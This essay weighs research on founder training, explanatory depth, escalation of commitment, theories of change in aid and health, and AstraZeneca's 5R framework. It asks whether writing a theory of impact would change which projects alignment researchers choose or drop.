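People in the theory group drew a "story tree", a diagram linking a problem to its possible causes and solutions. The researchers note that this may also have given them a better sales pitch, a possibility that matters a great deal for alignment. If customers and suppliers simply found these founders more convincing, the theory raised their profits without improving their decisions.

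### Founders who hadn't settled on a plan

Novelli and Spina examined whether the training's effect depended on how settled a founder's plans were. Before the London course began, founders estimated how likely they were to change their business radically, and the average estimate was 44%. Among founders who put the chance at about 17%, revenue was 38% higher in the theory group than in the comparison group. Among those with the average estimate, it was 13% lower, and among those who were sure they would change, it was lower still.

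Novelli and Spina suggest that settled founders used the theory to adjust details, which paid off quickly, while undecided founders used it to reopen basic questions, such as whether to send fitness trainers to people's homes or drive a gym around in a van. Undecided founders in the comparison group took whatever opportunities came up and earned money from them. Undecided founders in the theory group also became less certain about their future revenue.

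The trial lasted only nine months, so it can't show whether the reconsidering was worthwhile. Novelli and Spina were also looking for patterns instead of testing a prediction, so their finding needs confirming with other firms. If it is right, a theory is most disruptive for the people whose choices it could change most. A new alignment researcher deciding between several agendas looks more like the undecided founder than the settled one. Someone who judged the exercise by that researcher's output after nine months might conclude that it had failed when it was working as intended.

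The most recent trial compared teaching founders to use theories with teaching them to think like designers, who try to shape the future instead of predicting it. Alfonso Gambardella and Danilo Messinese, who both worked on the pooled study, divided 308 Italian founders into three groups and followed them for about a year and a half. One group learned to think like scientists, another like designers, and the third took a standard course. According to Bocconi University, where Gambardella works, the design group tended to keep going when they met obstacles, while the science group gave up sooner but had higher revenue on average. Both methods also made founders more willing to commit to a decision, which is a little surprising if theories work mainly by instilling doubt.

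The designers' results show that not every structured way of thinking leads people to quit. Something about predicting and testing seems to cause this. But in all of these trials, the same circle of researchers created the courses, ran them and reported the results. A trial by people with no stake in the method would add more than another by the same group.

### From founders to alignment researchers

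These trials make it more believable that a theory of impact can change what someone works on. We can't infer from them how often this would happen in alignment research, and there are several reasons to expect the rate to be different there.

Both the theory groups and the comparison groups in these trials had a written plan, because both filled in a canvas. The theory groups also spent several weeks saying why the plan should work, predicting what would follow, checking the prediction and hearing an instructor's comments. A researcher who fills in the "theory of impact" box on a grant form, and hears nothing back, is doing something closer to what the comparison groups did, and the trials give no reason to think that this changes anything.

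Founders also get answers quickly, as when the memory-card seller could look at the sales figures. Alignment researchers can't observe whether a technique will keep a future system from causing harm, so they have to rely on substitutes such as proxy tasks. They should drop a project after a failed test only if the result is evidence about the real goal, and they can disagree about whether it is, as Marks and Nanda did over sparse autoencoders.

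This problem affects some links in an impact pathway more than others. A team building a tool to detect deception can ask developers this month whether they would install it and how slow it could be before they switched it off. These are roughly questions about customers, and the founder trials are quite good evidence that asking such questions early leads people to abandon weak plans. The trials have no equivalent of the last link, from a working tool to a prevented disaster. If researchers test only the links that are easy to test, they may drop projects with visible practical problems and keep those whose flaws are harder to see.

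Alignment researchers also differ from the founders, whom the courses taught to behave like scientists. Most alignment researchers are scientists who already state hypotheses and run experiments, so a course has less to add. But scientists usually apply this discipline to their results, not to whether the results will be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran careful experiments on sparse autoencoders for a long time before testing whether the autoencoders helped with anything. Researchers like these might gain as much as the founders did if they applied the same methods to the usefulness of their work.

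Whether alignment researchers would then drop more projects depends on how good their projects are. The slides' prediction that more founders would quit relied on most start-ups being bad bets. Nobody knows the failure rate for alignment projects, partly because it is hard to tell whether one has succeeded. If most are unlikely to help, clearer thinking should lead researchers to drop more of them. But if mentors and funders have already weeded out the worst, clearer thinking might make researchers more confident and persistent, and a trial that counted only dropped projects would miss that benefit.

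The Tanzanian founders may mainly have learned to be persuasive, which would be a bigger problem in research than in business. Persuading more customers makes a business better, but persuading more funders brings in money without necessarily making a project more likely to reduce risk. If theories of impact work mostly by making projects sound convincing, the skill that raised founders' profits would help researchers defend work they ought to drop.

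A founder who gives up may leave business altogether, whereas a salaried researcher who drops a project normally starts another. The important question in alignment is whether the next project is better, and the trials provide almost no evidence on this. Nine of the 15 Tanzanians who gave up their projects began entirely new ones, five from the testing-only group and four from the theory group. Those numbers are far too small to show whether a theory leads to better second choices.

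The training's effect may not last. In Tanzania, interviewers' ratings of how well people used a theory rose sharply during the course and started to fall a couple of months after it ended. The difference between the London groups also became less clear with time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may have resolved their doubts and gone back to running their businesses. But if the habit fades that fast, a theory of impact written at the start of a three-year project might have little influence on decisions made in its second year.

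A trial with alignment researchers would be stronger evidence than any argument by analogy, but it would have to be large. If 29% of researchers would drop their project without a course and 39% would with one, as with the founders, a trial would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, one of the field's larger funding rounds, shortlisted 101 applicants. A trial that split them into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. Several funders and training programmes would have to run the same trial and combine their results, as the researchers who studied founders did after their first trial turned out to be too small.

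## Studies of planning, explanation and commitment

A trial with alignment researchers could show that writing a theory of impact changes their projects without showing why. Psychologists have studied two opposing ways that writing one might affect a choice. Trying to explain how a plan will work can make people realise how little they understand it, which might make them more willing to give it up. But people who are responsible for a plan sometimes put more into it when it goes badly, and publishing a theory of impact makes it clear who is responsible.

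### Finding out that you can't explain something

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding looked like on a seven-point scale. After rating all 48 items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, including how each step caused the next. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before.

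Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. One likely reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how its parts make it work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses. Someone who can pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may feel they know how Bluetooth works while knowing nothing about radio.

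Researchers could easily make a similar mistake about a project's impact. A team that knows what its deception detector is for may feel that it also knows how the detector will prevent a disaster. Writing out the impact pathway is much like Rozenblit and Keil's task, because the team has to explain the steps by which the detector would prevent the disaster. If the illusion extends to research plans, the team should become less sure that it understands its own plan. Whether it would then choose a different project is a separate question, and psychologists have studied a similar one.

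### From understanding to opinions

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether explaining a policy makes people's opinions about it more moderate. They recruited 198 Americans online and asked about six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant rated their understanding of all six, explained in detail how two of them worked, and then rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

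People's positions also became more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured how far each person's position was from neutral, on a scale from 0 for no preference to 3 for the strongest support or opposition. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have softened their answer because they felt they ought to after writing a poor explanation. To guard against this, the researchers asked the other 111 people for their position only after they had explained, and their average was lower still, at 1.19.

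The second experiment is the most relevant to theories of impact because it compared writing an explanation of how a policy worked with writing a list of reasons for one's position on it. People can list several reasons without knowing how the policy would achieve anything, because a reason can appeal to a value, a rule or a feeling. Only the group that wrote explanations became more moderate in its positions.

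If this is right, the wording of a form could matter a great deal. A researcher can answer "Why is this research important?" by saying that advanced AI may be dangerous and that we need to understand it. To answer "How will this result change what a developer does?", the researcher has to describe a mechanism. Many documents that researchers call theories of impact are closer to answers to the first question. Nanda's list of 19 theories for interpretability, for example, mostly gives reasons to value the field.

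But the statistical evidence for the difference was thin. Only 112 people remained in the analysis. The paper reports a p-value below .05 for the test of whether explaining moderated positions more than listing reasons did, but I calculate about .051 from the published statistic.

The third experiment tested whether explaining a policy affected what people did with money. After either explaining a policy or listing reasons, 92 participants could keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who started with the strongest opinions, people who explained were less likely to donate than people who listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining reduced donations. However, the experiment had no group that wrote nothing, so listing reasons might have raised donations instead.

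### The opinions didn't move again

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the best result. People again reported understanding a policy less after explaining it, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one passed a further check of whether the original study had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect that size.

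They did confirm an older finding that justifying a belief strengthens it. This suggests a drawback to using a form that asks researchers why their project matters, since answering may make them more attached to the project.

In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) ran a much larger set of studies with 5,139 people in Hong Kong, including some studies on more controversial policies. People who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions rather than more moderate ones. Hong Kong had recently been through a serious political conflict, so opinions there may have been unusually hard to soften. Even so, the original result now looks unreliable, while the effect on how well people feel they understand a policy has held up much better.

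People can lose confidence in their understanding and may still have reason to keep their opinion. Someone may favour a single-payer health system because they think everybody deserves care, and discovering that they can't describe how the system works doesn't give them a reason to abandon that belief. Many researchers also choose projects for reasons that don't depend on the pathway to impact, such as their skills, their supervisor or wanting to keep their job.

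Feeling ignorant also doesn't tell researchers whether to raise or lower their estimate of a project's value. Suppose a team put the chance that a tool would work at 30%, then wrote out the pathway and realised that it could defend anything from 10% to 50%. If 30% is still its best guess, the project is worth as much as before. The team also won't know whether the rival project is just as hard to explain unless it tries to explain that one too.

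Research choices could still be easier to change than political opinions. A voter who realises that they don't understand cap-and-trade has little to gain from reading about it, whereas a research team can run a test next week. None of these experiments gave people a chance to look for an answer and then decide again. The founders who dropped their projects after learning to state a theory had also learned to test it. Perhaps noticing a gap in a theory is useful mainly because it helps people see what to test.

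### Responsibility and bad news

In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's finance executive. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development. The other half read that an earlier executive had made the choice. Everyone then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

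Students who had made the first choice themselves and then got bad news gave that division about $13 million. The other three groups gave it roughly $8 million to $9 million. Students who had inherited the decision saw the same bad results and gave much less, so the difference seems to have come from having made the choice, rather than from a sensible decision to spend more on a struggling division. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

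In a 1979 follow-up, Frederick Fox and Staw made some students feel that their job was at risk and that their superiors had doubted the policy from the start. These students stuck to a failing policy most firmly. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* and found that responsibility for the original decision generally increases commitment. Much of that research used role-playing exercises like Staw's, in which students spent imaginary money, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a real laboratory.

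A published theory of impact is most likely to have this effect when its author chose the project, put their name to the argument and used it to win funding. Suppose a team gets a three-year grant to build a deception detector and finds in the first year that deception leaves different traces in different models. The team could admit that the pathway has failed, which might worry the funder. Or it could write that the detector will still be useful for studying individual models, which may be true but will be tempting to write either way.

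A theory that nobody has to defend should do less of this. So should one that states in advance which result would end the project, because continuing after that result would be embarrassing. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends something similar for science in general, arguing that explanations are always provisional and that preregistration and formal models help scientists notice what they don't understand. A team could also let someone who had no part in choosing the project decide whether it continues. That person would be in the same position as the students in Staw's study who gave less money. The DeepMind interpretability team partly does this with its check after two weeks, which ideally includes an outsider.

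Publishing a pathway doesn't always keep researchers committed to it. MIRI published its pathway in 2017 and said three years later that the research had largely failed. We don't know whether MIRI would have stopped the research sooner if it had kept the pathway private.

### Twenty years of theories of change

Aid agencies and health programmes have far more experience with these documents than alignment researchers do. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) began working formally with theories of change in 2010, and by 2014 most donors required one. If writing one often changed a programme, those changes should be well documented by now.

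Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people at 25 organisations for *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*, a report for DFID. The interviewees thought the approach worked best as a habit of questioning assumptions, and felt strongly that it would quickly become a "compliance exercise" if funders made it compulsory. One interviewee suggested "circuit-breaker" reviews for complex programmes, which may have to change as they go along. These would examine both the programme and its theory to decide whether to end, change or expand the work.

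Most of Vogel's report is advice, and some of the organisations in it had volunteered, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. The report includes a few cases in which the exercise seems to have affected a design. Planners of a DFID road-building programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo acknowledged gaps in their knowledge and responded by adding a research team to investigate problems as conditions changed. This resembles the testing that a theory of impact is supposed to encourage, but the planners might have wanted a research team anyway in such an unstable place.

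In *Theories of Change in International Development*, Valters (2014) studied the Asia Foundation, which runs programmes on subjects such as local mediation and community policing. Valters drew on research and interviews in Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Timor-Leste, and spent six months with the foundation in Sri Lanka.

The offices used their theories very differently. A programme director in the Philippines reported sometimes going through three versions in a day, and the office regularly had its own staff and outsiders criticise them. Other offices revisited theirs mainly because they had to submit them to DFID. The Philippine revisions don't show that the programme changed, since staff may have been rewriting the theory to match what they were already doing. The director described the question as "is that what we understand is going on?", which could lead staff to change the programme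 or just rewrite the theory.

Staff often said that the exercise had sharpened their thinking. Tom Parks, a former regional director, called it "a great way of discrediting bad theories" and said the foundation had seen this happen, but Valters doesn't say which theories were discredited or what happened to the programmes. Another manager described young people in Cambodia who wanted money to campaign online against illegal logging. The manager asked them deeper questions than before, but Valters doesn't report whether they got the money.

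There is clearer evidence that theories harden. When outside researchers challenged the theories, some staff resisted because they were attached to their ideas about how change happens and had, to some extent, committed to them "through funding and documentation". Changing the theory could cause trouble with a donor. In Nepal, office staff and even the local mediators came to use claims from the theory that had little evidence behind them when they talked about their work. This shows a document making people surer of something they had little reason to believe, though it isn't quite escalation, because nobody was putting more and more money into a failure.

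Other theories were too vague to call any work into question. An academic adviser deliberately made the Timor-Leste theory "abstract" and "nebulous". In Sri Lanka, the foundation had supported mediation for more than twenty years on much the same principles, while the benefits it described to donors grew to include social harmony and better relations between people and the state. This looks like the performative writing that British academics said they did in grant applications.

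The Philippines office didn't have to publish its theories, and the programme director thought this was why they were useful. This is only one office, and its managers were unusually keen on the approach. But the director's view fits the escalation experiments, and it suggests that an alignment team might do well to keep two documents, a frank one for itself and a tidier one for funders.

### What the health papers leave out

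Breuer, Lee and colleagues (2016) come closest to counting how people use these documents. For *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions*, they searched journals, databases and funders' websites up to the end of 2013 and found 62 papers about health programmes that used a theory of change.

| What the papers reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Using the theory to evaluate the programme | 49 of 62 |
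| Writing the theory in advance | 27 of 62 |
| Using the theory to develop the programme | 18 of 62 |
| Writing the theory afterwards | 12 of 62 |
| Finding a point where the theory broke down | 4 of 62 |
| Using the theory to monitor the programme as it ran | 2 of 62 |

To show that a theory changed a choice, a paper must first show that the theory came before the decision. Fewer than half of the papers can do this, because twenty didn't report when the theory was written.

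Of the 44 theories that the papers showed or described, 40 included the long-term goal, but only seven included any assumptions. The goal is the part least likely to change anyone's mind, since people running a malaria prevention programme, for example, already want less malaria. An assumption that the programme depends on could give them a reason to stop if it turned out to be false.

Some of the 18 papers on developing a programme describe a theory of change influencing the plans. In Ethiopia, Malawi and Rwanda, one team used a theory of change to work out what was keeping essential medicines from community health workers, then chose measures to address those bottlenecks. Another team used a theory of change to refine plans for mental health care in five countries. In both cases the theory was part of a larger effort that included new research or workshops with local people, so it is hard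 to say what writing it down added.

The numbers come from what people chose to report. A team might have changed its programme halfway through without mentioning the theory's part in it, and Breuer and colleagues complain repeatedly that the papers give little detail. The numbers therefore don't show how often a theory changed a programme, and neither does the work of Vogel or Valters. This is a disappointing record after two decades and a great many documents, though partly because people seldom tried to find out.

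### Do organisations that plan do better?

Research on strategic planning provides better quantitative evidence, but on a broader question. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. Organisations that did more strategic planning tended to perform better. The relationship was moderate overall, and strongest both for formal planning and when researchers measured performance by whether an organisation achieved its goals.

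Good management could produce both the planning and the performance. Suppose 80 of 100 well-run organisations plan, as do 20 of 100 badly run ones. If planning has no effect, and 60% of the well-run organisations and 30% of the badly run ones succeed, then 54% of the planners will succeed, compared with 36% of the others.

Success can also lead to planning, because a successful organisation can afford to send its managers away for two days with a facilitator. If the same manager rates both the planning and the results, an optimistic manager will rate both highly. Organisations that plan formally may also achieve more of their goals because they set goals they know they can reach.

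Even a perfect experiment on strategic planning would not fully answer our question, because a plan might improve performance by getting everyone to work on the same thing without changing what that thing is. That would help alignment researchers, but in a different way from choosing a better project.

### AstraZeneca's five questions

The drug company AstraZeneca offers a case in which explicit criteria did apply to the choice of research projects. Its success rate between 2005 and 2010 was below the industry average. Cook, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline*, went back over its projects from those years to find out why they had succeeded or failed, and drew up five tests known as the "5R framework":

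- Right target: does the molecule that the drug acts on really drive the disease?
- Right tissue: does enough of the drug reach the right part of the body?
- Right safety: is the drug safe enough at the dose it needs?
- Right patient: can doctors identify the people it will help?
- Right commercial potential: will it be worth more than the treatments that already exist?

These five are load-bearing assumptions, though the company didn't use that term. A drug that never reaches the tumour is useless, however well it does on the other four. The company also wanted a culture of "truth-seeking", in which teams would look for reasons to stop weak projects instead of trying to move as many projects as possible to the next stage.

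Morgan, Brown and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca*. The share of candidate drugs that made it through phase III, the final large clinical trials, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. A proportionally smaller improvement at each stage could produce this rise. If a drug has to pass four stages with equal odds, raising its chance at each from 45% to 66% is enough.

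The dates make it hard to credit the framework alone. The company revised its strategy in 2011, and a candidate usually takes more than five years to get through phase III. The 2012–2016 figure must therefore combine results from different drugs at different stages, and many of those in late trials must have been chosen before the framework existed. The framework could only have affected which of those the company continued.

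AstraZeneca changed much else in those years. It got a new chief executive in 2012, concentrated on fewer diseases, cut jobs and moved much of its British research to Cambridge. Better genetic data were also making it easier for every company to pick targets. A company that reforms itself after an unusually bad spell will probably improve somewhat whatever it does, because such spells are usually partly bad luck.

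A success rate also doesn't show how many drugs a company tries to develop. A 4% rate yields four drugs from 100 candidates, and a 19% rate yields the same four from 21. Having far fewer failures would save a great deal of money, but patients would have no more medicines. Alignment funders who judged themselves by the share of projects that worked could similarly score well by avoiding anything risky.

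AstraZeneca employees reported these results, and there was no randomized control group of similar companies working without the framework. It would help to know which projects AstraZeneca stopped, which of the five tests each one failed, and whether managers would have stopped it under the old system. If some research departments had adopted the framework a few years before others, their records could come close to answering this.

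Alignment researchers would find it hard to copy how AstraZeneca arrived at its five questions. The company had years of failed drugs to learn from, and trials had shown fairly clearly that the drugs failed and often why. Nobody has a comparable set of alignment projects whose effect on AI risk is known, so researchers have to guess which assumptions matter most.
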